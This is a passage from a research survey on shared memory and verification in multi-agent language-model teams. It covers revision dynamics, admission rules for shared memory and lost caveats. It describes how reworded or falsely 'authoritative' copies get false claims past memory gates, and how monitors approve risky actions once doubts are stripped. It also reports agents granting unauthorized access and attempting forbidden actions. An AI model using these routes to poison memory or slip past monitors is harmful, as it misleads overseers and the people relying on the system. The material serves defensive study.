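In *MarkovScale*, too, repeated rethinking improved one model's accuracy and eventually reduced another's. An 8-billion-parameter model started at 71.1% on school mathematics problems and reached 90.5% with up to eight rounds of rethinking and 90.8% with up to 64. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, started at 85% on a set of competition problems, rose to 87.5% with eight rounds and fell to 80% with 64. Each problem in that set is worth 2.5 points, so the model ended two problems below its starting score.

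*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rarely kept rising after the first one or two rounds of correction. Free-form answers kept changing in later rounds, which made some correct answers worse. Multiple-choice answers tended to stay the same, even when they were wrong.

The model's main weakness is that it uses average rates. A wrong answer that has survived several rounds is probably harder to repair than a fresh one, so *f* may fall as revision continues. *MarkovScale* tried to estimate the rates for individual questions, but the estimates were too unstable to use. Yang and colleagues tested only revision without outside feedback, and each round started from only the latest answer. An agent that can see all its earlier drafts may behave differently.

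*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the same mathematics to argue for many rounds of revision. If each round is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, the share of right answers eventually settles above 50%. Even when spoiling is more likely, a vote among several separate chains of revision can still pick the right answer if the wrong answers differ from one another. The argument for voting is weaker for models that tend to make the same mistake.

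A verifier can raise the limit by protecting right answers from revision. If revision repairs 40% of wrong answers and damages 20% of right ones, a system that revises everything tends to 67% accuracy. In TeamBench's pooled results, verifiers rejected 50.6% of wrong work and 6.6% of good work. If the system revises only what a verifier with those rates rejects, *f* is 0.506 × 0.4, or about 0.20, and *b* is 0.066 × 0.2, or about 0.013. The limit rises to 94%, although the verifier misses about half of the errors each time. This estimate is optimistic, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts every time is never revised.

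Reducing damage is especially valuable for systems that are already accurate. Liu and Meng found that asking a model to verify its answer before changing it cut the damage rate from 2% to zero, and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. If *b* is exactly zero and *f* is not, accuracy approaches 100% with repeated revision. Yang and colleagues observed this when they gave their models a perfect verifier.

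### When corrections arrive late

These calculations assume that each correction applies to the latest answer. In a team, a verifier may still be examining one version while agents move on to the next. If its corrections arrive late, agents can try to correct an error they have already fixed.

A model from control theory describes this for claims that can be too high or too low, such as an estimate of stock. It gives the agents' errors in the next round as

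*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *ηLe*ₜ − *ηκe*ₜ₋ᵈ + *ηg*.

- *e*ₜ lists how far each agent's estimate is from the truth in round *t*.
- *ηLe*ₜ is the pull of an agent's neighbours. *L* describes who listens to whom, including any agents that always hold the true value, and *η* sets how far agents move in one round.
- *ηκe*ₜ₋ᵈ is the verifier's correction. It has strength *κ* and responds to the errors of *d* rounds earlier.
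- *ηg* is a constant push away from the truth, for example from agents that keep repeating a false figure.

The agents' errors can be broken down into patterns, called modes, each of which fades at its own rate. The slowest mode matters most, because it tolerates the least correction. In the limit where neighbours have almost no pull on it, and leaving out the constant push, its size *x* follows

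*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − *kx*ₜ₋ᵈ,

where *k* = *ηκ* is the share of the old error that agents subtract in each round.

Suppose an estimate is 10 units too high, the delay is two rounds, and agents subtract the whole reported error (*k* = 1). The error goes 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, 40. The estimate is right after one round, but agents keep subtracting because the verifier still reports the old error. With *k* = 0.3, the error goes 10, 7, 4, 1, −1.1, −2.3, −2.6 and then fades toward zero.

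To find the greatest stable strength, look for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. Such a swing has the form *x*ₜ = *z*ᵗ, where *z* is a complex number of size 1 and angle *θ*. Substituting this gives *z* − 1 = −*kz*⁻ᵈ. The two sides must have the same size, so *k* = 2 sin(*θ*/2). They must also have the same angle, so (π + *θ*)/2 = π − *dθ*, and therefore *θ* = π / (2*d* + 1). The ceiling is

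*k* = 2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2)).

The limit on correction strength is 1 for a delay of one round, about 0.62 for two, 0.45 for three and 0.28 for five. Weaker correction avoids the swings but leaves more of the error that the constant push causes. A team with slow verifiers therefore can't remove a persistent bias just by correcting harder.

Experiments with language models support only part of this. In one, software calculated the correction and agents were instructed to follow it, with *k* = 0.5. When the correction was five rounds old, estimates swung to both sides of the truth in 58–100% of runs, depending on the model. When the correction was current, this happened in 0–4% of runs. Agents can evidently pass on an unstable correction, but here they were instructed to follow the rule that made it unstable.

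According to a June 2026 account of the model, grounding answers in facts removes the instability caused by late corrections. A larger experiment that September was inconclusive. Three agents answered 400 questions alongside four peers that always gave wrong answers, and the verifier responded either to the agents' latest answers or to those from five rounds earlier. Agents declined to answer so often that the experiment couldn't show whether the delay made their answers swing more or less between right and wrong. The share of right answers was 59.8% without the delay and 61.2% with it on one set of questions, and 78.1% and 79.1% on the other, with both differences inside the margin of error. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that facts prevent the instability either, since an error that can't fall below zero can still rise and fall in cycles if wrong peers keep pushing it up.

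A harness can avoid much of the problem by recording, with each correction, which version of the entry the verifier examined. If the entry has changed since then, the harness rejects the correction and requests a new check. The extra check takes time, but it keeps a late correction from overwriting an entry that is already right.

### Where to put the correctors

A team with only a few correctors also has to decide which agents to watch. Under the same control model, it can choose them one at a time, each time picking the agent whose correction would most reduce a measure of how far random disturbances spread through the team. This method achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the greatest possible reduction in that measure.

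In a calculation with three groups of five agents, joined in a chain, eight correctors placed this way cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement cut it to 2.5 on average, and placing correctors at the best-connected agents cut it only to 2.9. The best-connected agents can be close to one another, so correctors placed there partly duplicate each other's work.

The rule's advantage over random placement is small, and a better score on its measure doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. In a six-agent example, the placement with the better score left slightly larger squared errors when each agent faced a constant push. The rule also assumes that two agents influence each other equally, which isn't true in the purchasing team, where C relies on A's entry but A never hears from C.

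## Which claims should enter shared memory?

A claim should enter shared memory when it has support from a source the team has good reason to trust, and that support is more than agents repeating one another. In tests, no simple rule could enforce both conditions. Rules that required independent sources rejected most true claims, and most rules that admitted enough claims to answer questions also admitted many false ones. The best rule relied on labels that marked some sources as authoritative, and it usually failed when a label was wrong.

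### Four possible decisions

When an agent proposes a claim, the system can share it, ask for more evidence, keep it private or abstain. Sharing puts the claim where every agent can retrieve it. Asking for evidence postpones the decision, for example until B has looked for amendments to the supplier's contract. Keeping the claim private lets A keep using its own note without C seeing it. Abstaining means taking no position, which suits a claim with credible evidence on both sides.

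Checking a claim before it enters shared memory is safer than removing it later, because agents build new entries on old ones. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) studies skills that agents write down after finishing a task. It reports that deleting a bad skill and every skill derived from it worked better than deleting the bad skill alone, and it proposes that three different critics review each skill before an agent can store it.

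A gate can also be too strict with some kinds of claim and too lenient with others. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) proposes a separate confidence threshold for each category of claim, because claims with the same confidence score can be more accurate in one category than in another. A model that is 80% confident might usually be right about dates but often wrong about a customer's preferences.

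### Five ways to decide

Most admission rules are variations on five ideas:

- Sharing everything admits every claim.
- A majority vote compares the sources that support a claim with those that contradict it.
- An independent-sources rule groups sources that seem to copy one another, counts each group once, and requires at least two groups.
- A source-type rule admits a claim if a recent document of an authoritative type, such as an official register, supports it and nothing contradicts it.
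- A model acting as judge reads the claim, its sources and the existing entries, and picks one of the four actions.

The third rule concerns how agents in a team come to agree. Suppose A records that the supplier's contract ends on 31 March, B reads the entry and restates it, and C repeats B. Three agents now agree, but all of them depend on A's reading of one document.

None of the five would reliably keep A's date out of shared memory. Even the source-type rule would admit the date unless the amendment was also visible, because a signed contract is an authoritative document.

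### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests these rules with the Correlated Promotion Benchmark. In its main part, a team of six agents works for six rounds. In each round, the agents read the documents assigned to them, retrieve entries from the shared store and propose claims. The admission rule being tested determines which claims to admit, and the store logs every write and retrieval. At the end, a separate reader answers a question using only the store, or replies "unknown" if the store doesn't contain the answer.

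In one scenario, an agent reads in round 2 that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle its head, while another agent reads that the board appointed Maro Dain. In round 4, a register document confirms Kyle's appointment. A good rule would let the claim about Kyle into the store and keep the claim about Dain out. All the scenarios are fictional, so the researchers know which claims are true and which documents are copies.

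The experiments covered 100 configurations with each of four model families: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each run, the same model served as the agents, the reader and, where the rule needed one, the judge. The table gives the range across the four families. Its last column covers only scenarios that have a true answer.

| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Reader gives false answer | Reader gives true answer |
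|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source type | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

In Li and colleagues' comparison, only the source-type rule kept false answers rare while still letting the reader answer most questions. Its false-answer rate was 6–9%, compared with 22–47% for the other rules that still let the reader answer. The second range excludes Claude Opus 5 as judge, which reduced false answers to 19% but kept only 40% of the true answers.

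The independent-sources rule led to few false answers mainly because it left the store nearly empty. It admitted a smaller share of the true claims than of the false ones. A rule that needs two sources would also keep many claims out of real stores. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a library of advice that agents had drawn from their own runs, in which 144 of the 191 guidelines rested on a single lesson.

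The share of false claims that a rule refuses can be a misleading measure. With Llama agents, the majority vote refused 89% of false claims, yet the reader gave the false answer in 45% of configurations, compared with 47% when there were no restrictions. The agents repeated false claims many times, mostly without citing a source. The vote blocked most of the repetitions, but one admitted copy was enough to mislead the reader.

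The 6–9% for the source-type rule should also be read with caution. Every false entry the rule admitted came from the ten configurations per family in which a false document carried an authoritative label, so a benchmark with more such documents would have produced a higher figure. The rule doesn't help when no document has the right label. In one group of scenarios that lacked authoritative sources, the reader never gave the true answer.

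A second part of the benchmark scores decisions on 400 fixed test cases. Claude Opus 5 shared 8% of the claims it should have withheld, while the three smaller models shared 23–29%. But Claude kept 54% of all claims private and was not better overall at telling the cases apart. Its choice of action matched the benchmark's in only 41% of cases, the lowest rate of the four models. The judges almost never abstained, even in high-stakes cases where abstaining was correct.

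### When the reader sees a single false entry

When the store held one false entry and no competing true one, the reader repeated the falsehood in 97–99% of 553 tests, depending on the model. A reader with no other source therefore offers almost no protection against false entries that the rule admits. This does not show that the models were especially gullible, because they were instructed to use only the store. When the rule had admitted nothing, the reader replied "unknown" in all 1,551 tests.

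A true entry alongside the false one helped a lot. The reader gave only the false answer in 24 of 160 such tests, and gave both answers in another 46. All of these tests used scenarios like the county board's, where an authoritative confirmation arrives later, so the benefit may be smaller without that confirmation.

### How to get a false claim past each rule

Li and colleagues also gave one agent a false document together with a copy of it. The copy was exact, reworded, or reworded and labelled as a register document. The table shows how often the reader then gave the false answer. Each figure covers 40 configurations, or 20 in the last two rows.

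| Rule | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy with authoritative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| Model as judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Independent sources | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Source type | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Independent sources, copies detected by meaning | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Independent sources, copying fully known | 0% | 0% | 0% |

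The ordinary independent-sources rule detects copies by similar wording, so it counts a paraphrase as a second source. A more careful version treats two documents as one source if a model finds that each implies the other. This catches most paraphrases, but it can also merge two witnesses who independently report the same fact, because their statements imply each other too. The test does not measure how often this would happen.

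The source-type rule stopped both unlabelled copies because it admits no claim based only on ordinary web text, not because it detected the copying. When the label changed, the rule admitted the same false claim in most configurations.

The rule in the last row is hypothetical, because it uses information about copying that no real system would have. It looks perfect only because every false claim in this table rests on a copy. In a further test with two of the model families, a false claim had support from a second document that was not a copy. The rule admitted that claim in 95% of configurations and comparable true claims in 90%. It also refused every true claim that had only copied support.

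Knowing who copied whom shows how many separate observations there are, but not whether any of them is right. In the purchasing example, two documents written independently before the amendment would both give the old date, 31 March.

Asking agents to report what they copied probably won't fill the gap. Agents in the benchmark were told to name any shared entry a claim relied on, but some models did so much more often than others, so the researchers treat the reports as a lower bound on how much agents copied.

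### Two published systems under the same test

Li and colleagues also ran parts of two existing systems in the benchmark. One of them, Mem0, compares each new memory entry with the old ones and merges duplicates. Without an admission rule, it held a false entry in 50–62% of configurations, almost the same as the benchmark's own store (50–63%). Merging reduced the number of entries, in one case absorbing 86% of those admitted, but it mostly combined false claims with false entries already in the store. When the source-type rule screened entries first, false answers fell to 6–9%, the same as with that rule alone.

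*A-MemGuard* (2025) describes a defence that looks for agreement among several memories. The benchmark used this consistency check as an admission rule, comparing each claim with its cited sources and the five most similar entries. The check missed most false claims because each came with a document that supported it, which left no inconsistency to detect. It rejected 18% of false claims with Llama agents and at most 1% with the others. With Claude agents, it withheld about half of all claims, including a third of the true ones but none of the false ones.

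### Do agents make false entries worse by reading them?

Agents that read a shared store might multiply its errors, since each can repeat what the others have written. To test this, Li and colleagues compared runs in which the agents could read the store with runs in which only the reader at the end could. They shared every claim and ran 60 configurations each way.

| | Claude Opus 5, reading | Claude Opus 5, not reading | Qwen3.5-9B, reading | Qwen3.5-9B, not reading |
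|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per configuration | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False entries written in total | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Reader gives false answer | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

Without the store, Claude agents proposed about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false entries barely changed, because the false claims had come from the documents. Reading the store mainly led agents to add agreement and commentary.

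This result is narrow. Under a rule that shares everything, a false claim enters shared memory the first time it appears, so further agreement can't affect its admission. Extra agreement could matter a great deal under a rule that counts supporters, but the experiment didn't test one. It also ran for only six rounds, which gave errors little time to build up.

### Checking a claim against its source

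The rules so far count or classify sources. Another option is to ask a model whether the source text supports the claim. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, do this in three steps:

1. The model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the text supports the claim, where 0.5 means that the text is ambiguous.
2. The system repeats the question, five times by default, and averages the ratings.
3. It admits the claim if the average is at least 0.7.

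The researchers tested the gate on a set of facts, half of them wrong. In short synthetic texts, the gate admitted all the correct facts, and only 1.2% of the facts it admitted were wrong. They call this an upper bound on the gate's performance, since the errors were easy to spot and the same family of models had written the texts. In two sets of real conversations, where the researchers created each wrong fact by making a single change, 34.1% and 36.7% of the admitted facts were wrong.

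The gate behaved very differently in the two sets, despite the similar figures. When half of the facts are wrong, the false-acceptance rate is *c* / (1 − *c*) × *R*, where *c* is the share of accepted facts that are wrong and *R* is the share of right facts that are accepted. In the first set, *R* was 58%, so the gate rejected 42% of right facts and accepted about 30% of wrong ones. In the second, *R* was 93%, so it rejected only 7% of right facts but accepted about 54% of wrong ones. Many facts in the first set were only implied or spread over several turns, and the prompt asked for explicit support.

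Increasing the number of ratings from one to ten improved precision on the synthetic texts by at most one or two points, as expected when the same model gives every rating. Changing the model mattered more. With Llama-3.3-70B, 19% of the admitted facts in the first set of conversations were wrong.

The conversation tests were also easier than they look. Zhang and Li put the right facts into memory beforehand, and the gate searched that memory for context, so it had a good chance of finding the correct version of each fact.

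### When the store itself is wrong

A gate that checks new claims against existing ones can do harm if the existing ones are false. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer a question using eight records drawn at random from its store, write its answer back, and repeat this 150 times. The store started with ten records and never deleted any. When most of the starting records were true, a gate that favoured the majority view helped or made no difference. When nine of the ten were false, the gate worsened the results for all five models and left the stores 99.3% false, because it kept out corrections.

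Outside evidence did more good when it arrived early. Chen and colleagues added 15 true records over the 150 steps and counted how many stores ended up mostly false:

| When the true records arrived | Stores that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

All three schedules added the same number of true records, but a record added while the store is new makes up a larger share of what the agent reads, so it has more influence on what the agent writes next. These results come from 15 runs per schedule, and the schedules ranked the same in a larger test with 220 runs. Both used random retrieval, and the outcomes changed a great deal when the researchers ranked records by similarity instead. Still, a team with limited time for careful checking would do well to use much of it on the first entries.

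### EDV: several agents must approve a lesson

Agents also store lessons about how to do a task, and these can preserve a mistake. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order. It stores advice to reorder them and try the certificate again.

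Their remedy, EDV (Execute–Distill–Verify), separates the agents that do the work from the one that draws the lessons:

1. Two agents built on different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model compares the four attempts, along with the rules and the feedback from tools, and proposes one to three lessons.
3. The first two agents review each lesson separately. It enters memory only if both approve.

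The reviewers look at the existing evidence but do not test the lesson. The table shows what each reviewer alone would have admitted from a set of lessons that people had labelled right or wrong.

| Who must approve | Wrong lessons admitted | Right lessons refused | Admitted lessons that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Reviewer A | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| Reviewer B | 32% | 12% | 91.7% |
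| Both | 12% | 18% | 96.5% |

If the reviewers' errors were independent, both would approve about 13% of the wrong lessons (0.40 × 0.32). The observed figure is 12%, which is much better than the result for most panels of models. This may be luck, because the sample could be small. The paper gives no counts, but its percentages would fit a pool of 125 lessons with 25 wrong ones, only three of which passed both reviewers.

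Of the lessons stored for a set of retail tasks, 5% presented a mistake made during the work as correct. The share was 11% when one model compared four of its own attempts, and 22% when an agent reflected on a single attempt. Such lessons affect later work. When an agent retrieved one, it repeated the mistake in 50% of 60 runs and completed the task in 40%. With the lesson removed, it repeated the mistake in 30% and completed the task in 55%. With the lesson corrected, it repeated the mistake in 20% and completed the task in 65%.

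The review step added only a little to performance. On retail tasks that EDV had already seen, the success rate was 82.2% without memory, 87.1% with EDV's lessons but no review, and 88.6% with review. Most of the benefit came from comparing several attempts. On new tasks in three domains, EDV averaged 85.1%, compared with 76.4% without memory.

Zhu and colleagues froze the memory before testing and had a single agent read it. An earlier version, *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (2026), described writing approved lessons to shared or private memory, but these results do not show how the method would work when a team keeps adding to a shared store. The review prompt also puts earlier lessons in the same field as the official rules, so a reviewer could mistake a bad old lesson for policy.

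### Sending doubtful claims to people

When a system can't tell whether support is independent, it can ask a person. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, propose a policy, GovMem, that does this for claims drawn from records of agents' work. GovMem groups similar observations into one candidate entry and estimates how many independent sources the entry has, treating observations as linked if they share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event. It then looks for counterevidence and works out where the claim applies, such as in one version of a program. Finally, it promotes the entry to shared memory, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

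The researchers tried several policies on 120 candidates that people had labelled, 67 of them as safe to store. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| Policy | Safe entries stored | Unsafe entries stored | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 67 | 53 | 0 |
| Count sources and check where the claim applies | 66 | 39 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 65 | 7 | 45 |
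| Review everything not clearly independent | 59 | 2 | 59 |
| GovMem | 30 | 1 | 83 |

GovMem let in only one unsafe entry but sent 69% of candidates to a person for review. The much simpler policy in the row above was almost as safe and needed fewer reviews. Qi and colleagues accept this and suggest GovMem mainly for systems that need a detailed record of each decision.

That simpler policy did badly in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, where it behaved like the independent-sources rule. The two results are compatible because the labelled candidates came with information about how their sources were related, while the benchmark's version of the policy had to infer this from the wording. The benchmark also had no reviewer, so a true claim that the policy set aside stayed out of the store.

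A harder test used the public records of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. The researchers picked 133 candidates that mattered most for judging their policies, including 72 that GovMem's dependency check had promoted and 11 that had passed a stricter verification step. Two people reviewed each candidate and often disagreed about whether to reject it or investigate further, but they never both approved one. After settling their disagreements, they rejected 114, left 19 for further review and found none safe to store automatically.

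All 11 "verified" candidates failed. Their evidence was typically standard output from a testing tool, a list of files, or the agent's own account of its debugging. Such text shows that something ran, but a program that searches for signs of verification can easily count it as proof of the claim.

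## What happens to a claim's source and doubts once it is stored?

A claim's source and any doubts about it often disappear when the claim is stored. Many memory systems replace an agent's own words with a short fact, a step known as consolidation. This tends to drop whatever qualified the fact, so later agents treat it as settled.

Suppose agent A has read a supplier's contract and reports that it probably ends in March, but that A hasn't seen the amendment. Consolidation turns this into "the contract ends on 31 March". Agent C can't tell from this that A was unsure or that an amendment may exist. Losing the mention of the amendment is worst, because a checker could have used it to know exactly where to look.

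*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) traces part of the problem to the format of handoffs between components. The next component usually expects one answer, one query or one filled-in field, so an agent still weighing two dates has to pass on just one.

### Offhand remarks become facts

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what happens when an agent relies on such an entry. The agent controls access to a company's files. It compares a user's clearance (viewer, editor, admin or owner) with what each request needs, then grants, denies or escalates the request. In the main tests, a user named Alice is really a viewer, but someone has remarked in passing that she is now an admin.

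Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned every such remark into a standalone fact. One message mentioned the promotion in the middle of a complaint about a broken coffee machine, and mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." A third store, which keeps each message verbatim with its speaker, turned none of the remarks into standalone facts.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. Kwon counted an entry as laundered if it lacked words such as "said" or "noted", and a verbatim store always keeps the speaker. The remarks were also casual rather than doubtful, and several stated the promotion outright. A smaller test of another product, Zep, used explicit hedges in claims about 12 invented people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it turned 11 of the 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to somebody into plain facts.

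Keeping the original words didn't protect most agents either. With the verbatim store and no other warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no unauthorized grants, but the other four models made as many as they did with mem0's rewritten entry.

### Confident wording matters more than the source

Kwon put different versions of the false entry directly into the agents' prompts to separate the effect of its wording from the effect of its source. The table shows how often each model granted access it should have refused. The mix of requests caps this rate at 81%, because some requests are for actions that only an owner may take, not an admin.

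| Entry | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement that Alice is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, falsely attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
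| Recorded as an admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naming a claim's source in a memory entry made almost no difference to whether agents acted on the claim, but wording the claim itself as doubtful made a large one. The hedge "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models, although the stronger GPT-5.4 granted only 5% of requests when the entry was worded as hearsay. A general tendency to grant requests doesn't explain these results, because when Alice was an admin but an entry stated without hedging that she was a viewer, all three models tested wrongly refused her every time.

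### A true entry goes stale

The same harm can occur without anyone planting a false claim. In another test, Alice had been promoted, but the company later revoked the promotion. When the revocation came up in the same session, both mem0 and LangMem updated the entry, and the agent made no unauthorized grants in 16 requests. When the revocation happened outside that session, both kept the promotion as an unqualified fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

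Consolidation is only part of the cause. A verbatim store that never received the revocation would also hold the old promotion, though Kwon did not test one. But with the original remark, C could at least see when somebody said it and how casually.

### Why a label fails and a second source works

Kwon compared several remedies on both false and true entries. If every entry in the test were false, an agent that escalates everything would look perfectly safe.

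| What the agent receives | False entry: wrong grants | True entry: needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
| A flat statement | 77% | 0% |
| The statement with an "unverified" label | 18–77% | 0–74% |
| The statement with an order not to trust it | 0% | 100% |
| The statement and a reliable staff directory | 0% | 0% |

The label leaves the confident statement intact, and some models ignore the label. The order not to rely on the entry works on every model, but the entry is the agent's only information about Alice, so the agent then can't decide anything. Unlike the label and the order, the directory helps the agent tell a true entry from a false one, and it worked even when the entry was a flat statement with no warning. Kwon tested the directory with three of the five models. The directory was correct by design, so the result doesn't show what happens when it is out of date too.

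Another remedy is to change the consolidation step. When Kwon told the model that writes the memory entries to keep any hedge or attribution, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements that were originally made with confidence.

All of these scenarios are artificial, and each rate describes a small set of requests. The study can't show how often real stores contain such entries. Some companies might also want an agent to act on a stored clearance, and the grants would then follow company policy.

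### Labels that differ from entry to entry

Labels can work if they distinguish entries from one another. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but it comes from the user in one and from a tool or an assistant in the other. Only the user's statement authorizes an agent to act on the claim.

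The researchers ran seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from existing products, on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some entries implied an authority that the source didn't have. This happened to only 17.8% of the unauthorized claims on average, mainly because the models left 74% of them out of memory. Of the claims they stored, about two thirds lost the limits on their use.

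The researchers then gave agents the stored claim and a later task. Ideally, an agent acts when the user authorized the claim and holds back when nobody did.

| What the agent receives | Acts without authorization | Completes authorized tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
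| The claim with the strictest label that any source in the conversation would get | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim with its correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in the text and correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Like Kwon's order to distrust, the general warning and the strictest label suppress both good and bad actions, while the correct label blocks mostly bad ones. In a full run where a model assigned the labels itself, unauthorized actions fell from 59 out of 350 to none, and the number of authorized tasks completed hardly changed (139 and 140).

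These labels record whether a claim can authorize an action, not whether it is true. The benchmark also uses a simple rule that the user's own statements authorize actions and tool outputs don't. The purchasing team would need a different rule, because its best evidence is a signed document that an agent reads through a tool.

### Doubts lost between agents

A claim can lose its caveats before it is stored. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu studied monitors, models that approve or refuse actions another agent proposes. The test used 40 risky actions that would be legitimate only with verified authorization. One version of the handoff marked the authorization as the planning agent's unverified assertion, and the other stated that the action was authorized.

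Removing the marking raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5 14B, and from 6% to 99% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Six of the 11 monitors, all small open models, approved most requests even when they were marked, so the marking protected them much less or not at all.

Hu also measured how often ordinary processing removes the doubt. Summarizers presented the authorization as fact in 10–13% of their outputs, while models that compressed notes for memory did so in 36–90%. In a complete chain of summarizer, memory and monitor, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to 57–81%. The three monitors also rejected 47–100% of safe requests when the doubt was marked, but none after the chain had removed the marking.

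A better summarizer kept the wording about verification in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but monitors still approved 43–48% of risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorization first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. Telling monitors to require verified authorization solved the problem for two models, made it worse for a third and led a fourth to refuse many safe requests. Hu recommends attaching a separate status field to the claim but did not build one.

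Handoffs can also weaken statements that ought to stay firm. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer finds that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handoff describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent mentions that the approval is missing but tries to send the document anyway. Agents attempted the forbidden action in 85.2% of 128 runs with weakened handoffs. When the researchers restored the full requirement, including who could approve the action and what to do while waiting for approval, no agent attempted it.

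An instruction to check for authorization worked almost as well, cutting attempts to 1.6%, but it didn't repair the handoff for agents that read it later. Sun and colleagues designed many of their handoffs to make the requirement easy to lose, so these rates measure the effect of losing it, not how often it is lost. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) reports that capping a handoff at 25 words left nearly all its facts intact, but a score for how well the restrictions on their use survived fell from about 0.80 to 0.57.

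### Where conflicting facts disappear

Doubt can also arise when two sources disagree, but it survives only if both reach the same agent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks, such as by changing a company's revenue in some files but not others. Three models each did every task twice under three arrangements. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could read documents itself and delegate as it liked. In the third, the lead agent had to leave all the reading to workers, each with its own share of the documents.

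| | Single agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reach the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Both figures appear in the final report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The report flags the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Teams required to delegate flagged the fewest conflicts, although they read the most. Most of their loss came when workers reported to the lead. A worker that sees only one of the two conflicting figures has no reason to suspect it and may leave it out of its summary. When one worker happened to read both figures, these teams flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers read them, the teams flagged 10.0% and the single agent 18.9%.

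The single agent also failed to report most of the pairs it had read, so handoffs aren't the only weak point. Required delegation also changed several things at once, including whether the lead could open a document. Still, the purchasing team could easily fail at a handoff. If one worker summarizes the contract and another summarizes the amendment but leaves out the new date, the lead sees only 31 March and no conflict.

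### Storing the evidence beside the claim

A system can keep the original words next to a rewritten entry, so that the entry doesn't have to carry every qualification. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) shows how small a lost clue can be. When a user said "I am working at" a company, which suggests that the job may be temporary, models often stored that the user "works at" it. In 210 of 381 matched pairs, three models made this kind of change to "I am working at" but left "I work at" alone. They never did the reverse. The products mem0, Graphiti and Letta lost the same clue. An instruction to preserve tense fixed the problem in two models and made it worse in two others.

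The researchers then had a model store 120 facts both as free text and as records that included the user's exact words. Another model, GLM-5.2, could act on each entry or ask the user first. With free text, the original tense made almost no difference to its choice. With the records, GLM-5.2 acted only on the "works" version in 113 pairs and only on the "is working" version in 18. In a related test, several other models ignored the tense, and one acted more readily on "is working".

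MEMIR, a memory design from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, makes the separation a rule of the store. It has three main types of entry:

- Evidence entries hold the exact words of a conversation.
- Cues, such as names, dates and events, help the system find things but don't count as facts.
- Claims are the only entries that an agent may use as facts, and each must link to at least one piece of evidence.

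If a search finds a piece of evidence or a cue, the system follows its link to a claim, or drops the result if it isn't linked to one. The answering model then receives each chosen claim with its evidence and dates. In the purchasing example, C would get "the contract ends in March" along with A's sentence about the missing amendment.

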